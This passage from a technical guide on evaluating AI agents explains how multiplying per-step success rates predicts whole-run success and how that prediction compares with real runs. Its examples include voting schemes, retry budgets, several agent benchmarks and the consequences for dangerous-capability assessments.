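while for the other runs it is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.22. Difficulty alone can produce a gap almost as large as the observed one.

The number of errors may matter too, since a run with partial recovery must contain at least two, while a run with full recovery may contain only one. Recovery and success also partly overlap, because an error that prevents a correct final result is by definition one the agent has not corrected. Recovery probably still helps, since a run with a fatal error cannot succeed without it, but the study doesn't show how much.

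An experiment can get closer to the causal effect by changing only what happens after an error. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) compares runs that continue unaided with runs in which the harness refreshes the agent's view of its environment. Across 106 tasks, refreshing raised success by 6.6 percentage points when the agent's view was out of date and lowered it by 3.8 points when the view was current, though chance could explain either result. A recovery action can harm a run that doesn't need one. In a group of runs that were certain to succeed if left alone, an immediate refresh lowered success by 6.5 points, which chance is unlikely to explain.

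### Voting on a million steps

If an agent often misses its own errors, the harness can check for disagreement between several independent answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that uses this approach. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

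MAKER treats each move as a separate step. It asks a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for the next move several times, and accepts an answer once it is three votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. Every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k has a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins by k. The first contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so the chance of accepting the right answer is

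p^k/(p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Assuming one wrong answer is pessimistic, because wrong votes that disagree with each other are less likely to win.

The model was wrong in roughly one vote in 1,000. Without voting, the chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly would be less than 1 in 10^455. If a move needed a two-vote lead to be accepted, the chance would be 0.35, and with a three-vote lead it would be 0.999. MAKER made all the moves without an error.

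One successful run does not show that the success rate is 0.999, since an agent with a rate of 0.5 would also succeed half the time. But the run provides evidence for the formula beyond its final result, because the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round of voting, as the theory predicts.

Meyerson and colleagues had chosen the model and the required lead in advance, from error rates on a random sample of moves. These isolated rates carried over to the whole run for reasons that depend on the puzzle and on how MAKER divides it:

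- **Each call starts fresh.** The model receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, with no longer history. If every earlier move was correct, the model receives the same input in the full run as in a separate trial.
- **The steps are alike.** The error rate stayed almost constant as the number of disks increased, so a random sample of moves could represent a million of them.
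- **Every move has one known correct answer.** A program can grade it exactly, and votes for the same move match exactly.
- **A wrong vote does no damage.** The disks do not move until the voting ends, so the harness can discard an answer at no cost except the price of the call.

Errors also have to differ between votes. In two tests of the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. At an error rate of one in 1,000, each test would contain about ten errors, so the result rules out a fixed set of moves that the model always gets wrong. A few moves could still be unusually hard, and the full run did contain some, including one that took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce repeated errors, MAKER discards answers that are very long or badly formatted, because these often come from confused reasoning.

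Voting lowers the success rate on a step where the wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If each vote is right only 40 percent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the step's success rate to 23 percent. A single step like this would make a long task likely to fail.

Few workflows share all these features. In the data-analysis example, several statistical models may be acceptable, two correct reports will not match word for word, and the agent has to work out its own strategy, whereas MAKER received one in the prompt. Meyerson and colleagues leave creative decisions and the automatic division of tasks to future work, and report only preliminary results on multiplying large numbers.

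### Many attempts at the whole task

Even an agent with a very low end-to-end success rate may complete a task if it can keep trying. For dangerous tasks, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success within a budget of B attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that this chance depends heavily on the consequences of a failure. They count each try at a single step as an attempt, not each whole run.

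Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the first step, so it must pass k steps in a row to complete a k-step task. If it passes each step with probability p, the probability of k passes in a row from any given starting point is p^k. There are B − k + 1 possible starting points, so the chance of completion is at most (B − k + 1)p^k, or about Bp^k when B is large and completion is rare.

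When progress is saved, a failure uses up one attempt but doesn't undo the steps already passed. The agent needs k passes anywhere among its B attempts. When B is much larger than k, there are about B^k/k! ways to place them, so the chance of completion is about (Bp)^k/k!, as long as the expected number of passes, Bp, is small.

Take four steps with a success rate of 0.05 each. These are the exact chances of completing the task:

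| Attempts allowed | Full reset | Saved progress |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.00004 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.0003 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.0006 | 0.74 |

With ten attempts, the approximate formulas give 0.00006 and 0.0026, so they are too rough for budgets this small. They do explain how the chance of success grows with the budget. Doubling the budget roughly doubles the chance under full reset, but can multiply it by up to 2^4, or 16, under saved progress.

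Many tasks fall between these two rules. If the agent keeps its progress after the second of the four steps, it needs to pass two steps in a row, twice. With 100 attempts, its chance of finishing the task is then about 0.02.

### What a record of failures supports

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied both rules to the "Implement paper" test, in which the agents failed all ten trials at each of four steps. They asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 percent, at a confidence level of 97.5 percent:

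| Rule | Largest budget that the record supports |
|---|---:|
| Full reset, simple formula | 169 attempts |
| Full reset, computer-assisted proof | 185 attempts |
| Full reset, counted in whole runs | 166 runs |
| Saved progress | 10 attempts |

As calculated earlier, the record is consistent with a chance of at most about 1 in 16,600 of passing all four steps in a row. Under the simple formula, a 1 percent limit therefore allows 166 possible starting points for a streak, so B − 3 = 166 and B = 169. An exact calculation allows 185 attempts, because the formula slightly overstates the risk by counting starting points in the middle of a failed streak. The 185 attempts are consistent with the figure of 166 runs, since most runs would fail at the first step and the average run would use only about 1.1 attempts.

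Under saved progress, the same forty failures support a budget of only ten attempts, and an agent that never failed would use four of them. Larger budgets require far more evidence. To show that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-step task within a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 trials under full reset or about 16 million under saved progress, and every trial would have to fail.

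These limits depend on several assumptions:

- The agent has to pass every step in order, with no other route to the goal.
- A failure erases exactly as much progress as the chosen rule states, and every attempt counts toward the budget.
- The evaluator fixed the number of trials in advance, and the trials of each step were independent, with a constant success rate.
- The transport assumption holds, so the agent's chance of passing a step is never higher than it was in trials from prepared states.

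The last assumption has to hold after every possible sequence of earlier results, not just on average. It fails in the earlier example of companies with a weak password policy, where an agent that has passed the first step is certain to pass the next. The model would give an upper bound of 1 percent on the chance of completing that attack in two attempts, but the actual chance is 10 percent.

An agent that learns from its failures would also break this assumption. Duan and colleagues found that after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type in the same run, but from only 47.5 percent of later errors of other types. The agents may have learned, or some types of error may be easier to correct and so appear more often among the earlier recoveries. To test for learning, an evaluator can let the agent attempt the same step repeatedly with its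 memory intact, and compare early attempts with late ones. If the success rate rises, ten failures from fresh starts are weak evidence of how the agent would do on its hundredth attempt.

An evaluator also has to decide which reset rule fits the task. An intruder whom the defenders lock out may have to start again, while one who has copied a password may keep it through many later failures. If the rule is unclear and the task is dangerous, it is safer to assume that progress is saved, because for the same step success rates this never gives a lower chance of completion than assuming a full reset.

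## Checking the estimate against whole runs

The evaluator has to compare the product estimate with the results of whole runs, because trials of separate steps can't show whether the list of steps is right or whether the agent does as well on those steps during a whole run. Researchers who have made this comparison found estimates that were too low, too high or about right, depending largely on what counted as a successful run.

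### Ten tasks, graded in two ways

Højmark and colleagues made the most direct comparison. In addition to the 100 trials of each step described earlier, they made 100 whole runs of each of their ten tasks, using GPT-4o for six tasks and GPT-3.5-turbo for four. In every task, each step depends on the result of the one before. The conditions in the step trials closely matched those in the whole runs. Both used the same prompt, including the requests to submit intermediate answers, and trials that continued from a saved transcript kept the number of messages it had left, out of a limit of 30.

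The researchers graded the whole runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct answer to every step in the right order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted.

| Task | Steps | Product estimate (upper limit) | Strict success rate | Outcome success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Modify a program, run it and modify it again | 2 | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% |
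| Calculate a marathon runner's time to the Moon | 2 | 17.6% (23.2%) | 20% | 25% |
| Calculate with a Fibonacci number | 3 | 24.8% (32.8%) | 27% | 29% |
| Debug a program and use its output | 2 | 36.4% (45.2%) | 30% | 40% |
| Work out who gave no Secret Santa gift | 3 | 31.7% (39.8%) | 38% | 48% |
| Write and reuse a Collatz sequence script | 3 | 66.6% (75.3%) | 72% | 76% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 5 | 39.2% (47.7%) | 46% | 79% |
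| Calculate quantities of freon | 2 | 55.6% (64.9%) | 58% | 91% |
| Analyze a table of food sales | 2 | 76.9% (84.4%) | 73% | 95% |
| Repeatedly double a number | 8 | 95.2% (96.6%) | 96% | 96% |

The observed success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5 percent interval on one of the ten tasks under strict grading and on seven under outcome grading. The estimate was too low on all ten tasks under outcome grading.

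The average product estimate was 44 percent, compared with 46 percent for strict grading and 58 percent for outcome grading. Most of the 14-point shortfall from outcome grading therefore came from runs that reached the right answer without passing every step. On the freon task, 33 of the 91 runs with a correct final answer had a missing, wrong or misplaced intermediate submission. The bias depended less on the number of steps than on whether the agent could succeed without them. The doubling task had eight steps and almost no bias, while the freon task had two steps and a large bias.

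Højmark and colleagues attribute the underestimate to successful runs that do not follow the listed steps. They expect larger underestimates on more complex tasks, because their own tasks were unusually sequential.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar mismatch in mathematics problems between listed steps and the routes models take. It searched four models' unaided solutions for the answers to milestones on a prepared route. A solution contained a given milestone's answer in only 13.6 to 17.2 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 to 5.2 percent for milestones from other problems. Models may sometimes have passed a milestone without writing down its answer, but they probably often took another route.

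The count of seven tasks slightly overstates the evidence, because the intervals allow for chance in the step trials but not in the 100 whole runs. On the Collatz task, the outcome rate of 76 percent was only 0.7 points above the upper limit of 75.3 percent, and its standard error is about 4 points. Allowing for both sources of error, chance could explain the gaps on the Collatz and marathon tasks, but not on the other five. The one exception under strict grading is also weak evidence, because it rests on a single success. An agent with a true success rate of 0.3 percent would succeed at least once in 100 runs about a quarter of the time.

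GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, so the bias may be a different size for current agents. Its cause could apply to any agent, and a more capable one may have more ways to get around a listed step.

### Chains of up to 20 subtasks

*APIFlow-Bench*, from August 2026, provides a larger comparison using newer models. Its software generates 13 artificial systems, called worlds, which agents operate through APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange requests and data. Each subtask starts with something broken. In one, a nightly data transfer fails because an access token has expired, and the agent has to renew the token and report the latest reading with its reference number. To pass, the agent must both get the required value from the right source and submit a correct final answer.

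Nineteen models attempted 241 single subtasks and 226 chains of up to 20 subtasks, five times each. For each model and world, the researchers predicted the success rate on a chain by multiplying the pass rates on its subtasks when attempted singly. For chains of two subtasks, the pooled prediction was 84.3 percent and the observed rate was 84.4 percent, although large errors in individual worlds canceled out. For chains of 20, the prediction was 41.4 percent and the observed rate was 74.4 percent.

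Positive dependence between steps can make the product of their success rates too low. But the prediction and the observed rate measure different things here, so the gap between them does not show that dependence was strong. The prediction is the chance of passing all 20 subtasks. In a chain, the agent receives one condensed goal centered on the last subtask. The grader checks the final answer, the final state and only those earlier results that later work depends on, which are few by design. Half of the successful runs on these chains used 14 tool calls or fewer, which is fewer than one per subtask.

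If 20 steps have equal success rates and the product of those rates is 0.414, each step's rate is roughly 0.957. Seven independent steps at that rate would all succeed with probability 0.73, close to the observed rate. So if only about seven subtasks mattered in a typical chain, the whole gap between the product and the observed rate could arise even if the steps were independent.

The comparison also leaves out two worlds in which no model passed the 20-subtask chain. A reference solution passes both chains, but their graders check intermediate results that the condensed instructions do not mention. The observed rate across all 11 full-length worlds is 60.9 percent, and excluding these two raises it, but this does not explain the whole gap. Even if the product for both excluded worlds were 100 percent, the average prediction would be (9 × 41.4 + 2 × 100)/11, or 52 percent, which is still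 below 60.9 percent.

The researchers suggest that selective grading and correlated performance within a run both contribute, but they do not separate the two effects. A fairer test would multiply only the success rates of the subtasks each chain requires. If whole runs still did better than that product, the evidence for positive dependence would be much stronger.

Of the 219 failed runs on 20-subtask chains in the nine remaining worlds, 169 (77 percent) passed every check on the system's state and failed only on the final answer, because the agent submitted a wrong value, left out a field or did not declare an answer. Two worlds, with pass rates of 4.2 and 17.9 percent, accounted for 167 of these 169 failures. Delivering the answer was therefore a severe problem in those two worlds rather than a small risk in all nine. Agents passed about 92 percent of the time in the other seven, so the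 pooled pass rate of 74.4 percent describes neither group well.

### A particle physics workflow

The final success criterion also matters in a scientific workflow. *DrSai* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that analyzes data for BESIII, a particle physics experiment in Beijing. The system measures how often a particle decays in a given way. It divides the work into 12 subtasks and allows up to nine retries on each. The researchers tested eight models on ten measurement requests, with ten runs per request.

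In this evaluation, a run counts as an overall success if it produces two plots, one showing the distribution of a measured quantity and the other a curve fitted to the data. The fit is the ninth of 12 subtasks. The last three are writing code to calculate the decay rate, running it and summarizing the work, and failing any of them doesn't affect the overall success rate. Multiplying all 12 subtask rates would therefore give too low an estimate. If every subtask had a success rate of 0.97, for example, the product would be 0.69 for all 12 but 0.76 for the first nine.

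He et al. suggest comparing the overall success rate with the success rates on the subtasks before the fit runs, and report that they are consistent. This check is qualitative and doesn't multiply the subtask rates to test the product against the overall rate. To predict how often the system measures the decay rate correctly, an evaluator would need to include the last three subtasks and grade the final number.

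The study also shows a way to test whether a step is necessary. When the researchers disabled the component that turns the agents' instructions into specialized code, the success rate at the code-generation stage fell to zero and the later stages failed too, so the step was necessary, at least in this system.

### A product that is too high

The bug-fixing chains of Jin and colleagues show the opposite error. The first column below gives a product estimate for each model, calculated by multiplying its published success rates on first, second and third bugs when humans had already fixed the earlier ones. The other columns give the share of chains in which the model fixed every bug. All figures are averages over three agent setups.

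| Model | Product from human-fixed code | All bugs fixed, starting from human-fixed code | All bugs fixed, building on own patches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 33% | 24% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 22% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | 22% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18% | 20% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17% | 19% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12% | 13% | 9% |
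| Average | 23% | 20% | 17% |

The product is higher than the success rate on continuous work for every model. For GPT-5.5, the product is 33 percent, but the model fixed a whole chain 23 percent of the time.

Flaws in the agents' own patches explain only part of this. For the four models at the top of the table, the product is also too high when every bug starts from human-fixed code, which contains none of the agent's earlier mistakes. This may be because Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had fixed more than half the bugs from human-fixed code. That rule removes many chains in which agents would fail every bug, so the remaining failures are spread over more of the chains and fewer chains have no failures.

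### How to run the check

Peng and colleagues recommend calculating the prediction before seeing the results of whole runs, so that the evaluator can't adjust the steps to fit. A check can then proceed as follows:

1. Fix the steps, graders and budgets, and record the product estimate with its interval.
2. Make whole runs with the same agent and harness, on the same mix of tasks, starting from the beginning.
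3. Let each run continue after it fails a step, because it may still reach a correct final result.
4. For each run, record which steps it passed, where it first failed and whether the final result was correct.
5. Compare the conditional success rate of each step with its isolated rate.
6. Change the most likely cause of any gap and repeat the comparison.

Suppose an evaluator makes 100 whole runs of the original six-step data-analysis workflow and 100 isolated trials of each step, with these invented results:

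| Step | Whole runs that reach it | Whole runs that pass it | Conditional rate | Isolated rate | ln(isolated/conditional) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fetch | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Clean | 95 | 86 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Fit | 86 | 51 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Check | 51 | 41 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Plot | 41 | 37 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Report | 37 | 35 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

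The isolated rates multiply to 0.48, but only 35 runs passed all six steps. The logarithms in the last column sum to ln(0.48/0.35), or about 0.33. Peng and colleagues call this sum the horizon residual. A positive value means whole runs did worse than predicted. Nearly all of the residual here comes from the fit step, so the evaluator should look there first, although the cause may lie in an earlier step.

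The final results should be compared with the estimate separately from the step results. If 35 of 100 runs pass every step but 41 produce a correct report, at least six runs succeeded without passing every step. The success rates measured on isolated steps are then too high, since they predict that 48 runs would pass every step, and the list of steps is too narrow, since it excludes other ways to succeed. These errors partly cancel, so comparing only 0.48 with 0.41 would hide part of both.

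A table of failures can show where the list is wrong. *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, a guide for developers, recommends a grid with one row for each last successful state and one column for each first failure. In its example, a database agent failed 12 times between writing a query and running it, but only twice between choosing a tool and planning the call. The evaluator has to divide each count by the number of runs that reached that point to get a failure rate. Otherwise, an agent can appear to be bad at a step it often didn't reach. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to be poor at reusing information it had found earlier, but in most of those failures it had never reached the state it was supposed to reuse.

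**How many whole runs to make.** Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a product that is wrong by a factor of two, which is 0.69 on the log scale. For this to equal 1.96 standard errors, the relative variance of the success rate P measured in n runs, (1 − P)/(nP), must be about 1/8. If the step rates are already precise, the number of runs needed is therefore

n = 8(1 − P)/P.

This gives about 15 runs at a success rate of 35 percent, 150 at 5 percent and 800 at 1 percent. These are minimums, since an error of exactly this size would show up only about half the time.

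In the data-analysis example, 100 runs are enough to detect a twofold error but barely enough to confirm the smaller gap seen here, where the ratio of predicted to observed success is 1.39, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.01 to 1.91. The difference at the fit step is clearer, at about three standard errors.

If the estimate covers many workflows, the sample of whole runs should too. In *APIFlow-Bench*, GPT-5.5 passed 72.7 percent of its 55 runs on 20-subtask chains, but those runs came from only 11 worlds. The 90 percent interval for its success rate is 45.5 to 90.9 percent, about twice as wide as it would be if the runs were independent. Peng and colleagues recommend calculating the interval by resampling whole tasks, each with all its step trials and whole runs.

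A correlation in the logs may not reveal why the predicted and observed success rates differ. Peng and colleagues cite a software benchmark in which none of the 71 runs that compressed the agent's conversation history succeeded, compared with 8.9 percent of the others. Compression may have removed something the agent needed, or runs that were already failing may have lasted long enough to require compression. To distinguish between these explanations, the evaluator can run the same tasks with and without compression, keeping everything else the same. If the change also affects the step trials, the evaluator has to recalculate the prediction.

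Grading errors alone could also account for a small gap between the estimate and the success rate on whole runs. An audit that Peng and colleagues cite compared automatic tests with a separate review of the agents' work. The reviewers disagreed with tests written for the benchmark in 1.4 percent of cases, and with tests inherited from the original software projects in 32.4 percent.

### When whole runs almost never succeed

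Comparing the predicted and observed rates is a weak test of the product when both are close to zero. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), agents passed 23 to 44 percent of the checkpoints in office workflows but completed fewer than 4 percent of tasks. *SaaS-Bench* calls near-zero completion a mathematical inevitability for tasks with 10 to 20 checkpoints, which assumes that the checkpoints are roughly independent. An agent that passes each of ten checkpoints 44 percent of the time would complete about 0.03 percent of tasks if the checkpoints were independent, but 44 percent if the same runs passed all ten. Even a 1 percent completion rate would be more than 30 times the prediction under independence.

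When successes are this rare, an evaluator can test the product of the step success rates on only the first few steps. Suppose an agent passes each of six steps 46 percent of the time, which gives an end-to-end success rate of about 1 percent. Detecting a twofold error in the full product would take more than 800 whole runs. Detecting a twofold error in the product for the first two steps, which the agent completes 21 percent of the time, would take about 30 runs, and each could stop after the second step.

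*APIFlow-Bench* shows that an estimate that matches whole runs over these steps may not match them later. The evaluator should therefore compare the product of the step success rates with the success rate of whole runs at several lengths, and see whether the gap grows.

An easier variant of the task can test the later steps as well. For the data-analysis workflow, this might be a smaller dataset with fewer errors. Meyerson and colleagues did something similar when they measured error rates on smaller versions of their disk puzzle before attempting a million moves. The variant should keep the same steps and dependencies between them. If it removes the long history or ambiguous data that causes failures, the product of the step success rates may be accurate on the variant but wrong on the real task.

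A more capable agent can also supply successful runs, which will reveal optional steps and alternative routes. But it may use those routes more often than the agent under test, so its runs are better for correcting the list of steps than for calculating an adjustment.

### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Effect on the product | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs reach a correct final result without passing every step | Optional steps, variable order or another route | Too low | Merge or remove steps, or estimate each route separately |
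| Runs pass every step but the final result is wrong | A missing requirement or a lenient grader | Too high | Add the requirement, such as delivering the answer, or correct the grader |
| A step's isolated rate is above its conditional rate | Clean starting states, extra hints, a short history or a larger budget | Too high | Start from the agent's own saved states and match its history, instructions and budget |
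| A step's isolated rate is below its conditional rate | An unfamiliar starting state, missing context or hard instances that drop out early | Too low | Use saved states, and multiply rates within each instance before averaging |
| The agent fails a step in whole runs but later corrects it | The grader stops at the first error | Too low | End the step later, or include recovery in its pass rate |
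| Pooled rates agree but individual workflows do not | Errors that cancel | Varies by workflow | Report each workflow separately |
| The gap changes direction when the steps change | The result depends on how the evaluator divided the task | Unclear | Report the range and rely on whole runs |
| No whole run succeeds and the product is also near zero | Too little information | Unknown | Test the first steps or an easier variant |

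Several of these problems can occur together, so the evaluator should check each comparison even if the final numbers agree. After changing the steps or graders to remove a gap, the evaluator needs new whole runs to test the revised estimate. Otherwise the evaluator would be testing the correction on the same data used to make it.

### Which error matters for which decision

An underestimate is the dangerous error when an evaluator wants to rule out a harmful capability. In the program-modification task of Højmark and colleagues, the product estimate was 0.1 percent and its upper limit was 0.3 percent, but 3 of 100 whole runs produced the correct final answer. If the task had been harmful and the highest acceptable success rate had been 1 percent, an evaluator relying on the estimate would have wrongly cleared the agent. The upper limit was too low because it accounted for chance in the step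 trials but not for runs that succeeded without following the listed steps.

For such a decision, the evaluator should count every harmful outcome as a success, whatever route the agent took. Clean starting states that make the steps easier are acceptable here, but they do not make up for leaving out a route that the agent may use.

When an evaluator vouches for an agent's reliability, the dangerous error is an overestimate. Testing steps from clean starting states is then a serious problem because it can inflate the estimate, as the bug-fixing chains show. Leaving out some successful routes is less harmful because it makes the agent look less reliable than it is. The final check should also cover side effects that a customer would count as failures, such as duplicate payments.

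The two decisions also need different summaries of repeated runs. Across the 19 models on *APIFlow-Bench*, the share of tasks passed at least once in five attempts ranged only from 85 to 92 percent, while the share passed all five times ranged from 42 to 86 percent. Success in any attempt matters more when an agent can keep trying a harmful task, and success in every attempt matters more when an agent changes real records and cannot undo its mistakes.

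Evaluators can often establish that an agent is reliable from whole runs, without a product estimate. If the agent succeeds in all of 59 independent runs, they can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is at least 95 percent. Showing that an agent rarely succeeds at a harmful task takes many more runs. For the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, evaluators need about 300 runs without a success, and for 1 in 10,000 they need about 30,000. They are therefore most tempted to use the product estimate for dangerous tasks, where they are least able to discover from whole runs that it is too low.
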